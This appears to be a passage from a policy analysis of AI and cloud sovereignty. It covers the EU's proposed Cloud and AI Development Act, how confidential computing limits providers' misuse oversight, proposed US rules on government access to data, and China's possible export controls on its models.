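The EU may push more customers towards isolation. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels, from infrastructure located in the EU to full control of the supply chain, and public bodies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the aim is to ensure that no supplier can shut down such work. Chavez thinks the plan could take years and cost billions of euros for an uncertain return, since a European-owned service may still run on American chips or software. He adds that the Commission could certify foreign providers, and that binding American promises would give it grounds to do so.

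Confidential computing creates the sharpest conflict with safety oversight, because it prevents the provider from reading requests. CNAS recommends it for sensitive work in fields such as health, finance and defence, and reports that at least two American companies offer it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. A filter inside the protected system could in principle still block dangerous requests. Noticing that several accounts were working on parts of the same attack would be much harder, because that takes people who can compare what different customers are doing. CNAS would limit the subsidy to work that needs this protection, partly because of the cost, and that limit would also help protect oversight.

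Much of the demand for such secrecy comes from fear of the American government, not of the provider. A US court or intelligence agency can order a company to hand over the same logs it uses to find attackers. Chavez proposes that, in ordinary criminal cases, Washington should ask an allied government or hospital for its data, and give it a chance to object, before going to the provider. For foreign intelligence, he wants Congress to write the existing limits and rights of redress into law. If allies trusted those rules, they might let providers keep checking their prompts for signs of misuse. A guarantee against cut-offs would not achieve that, because an ally with assured access might still not want Washington to see its prompts.

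Washington may feel less need to offer any of this if China becomes a less reliable alternative. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cited reports in July that Beijing was considering tighter controls on its most advanced models, and CNAS has since written that Beijing announced draft export controls. If Chinese developers stop releasing the weights of their best models, the Chinese models an ally could fall back on will become outdated, and access to American models will become more valuable. But an ally that expected both countries to withhold their best models would have more reason to pay for one of its own.
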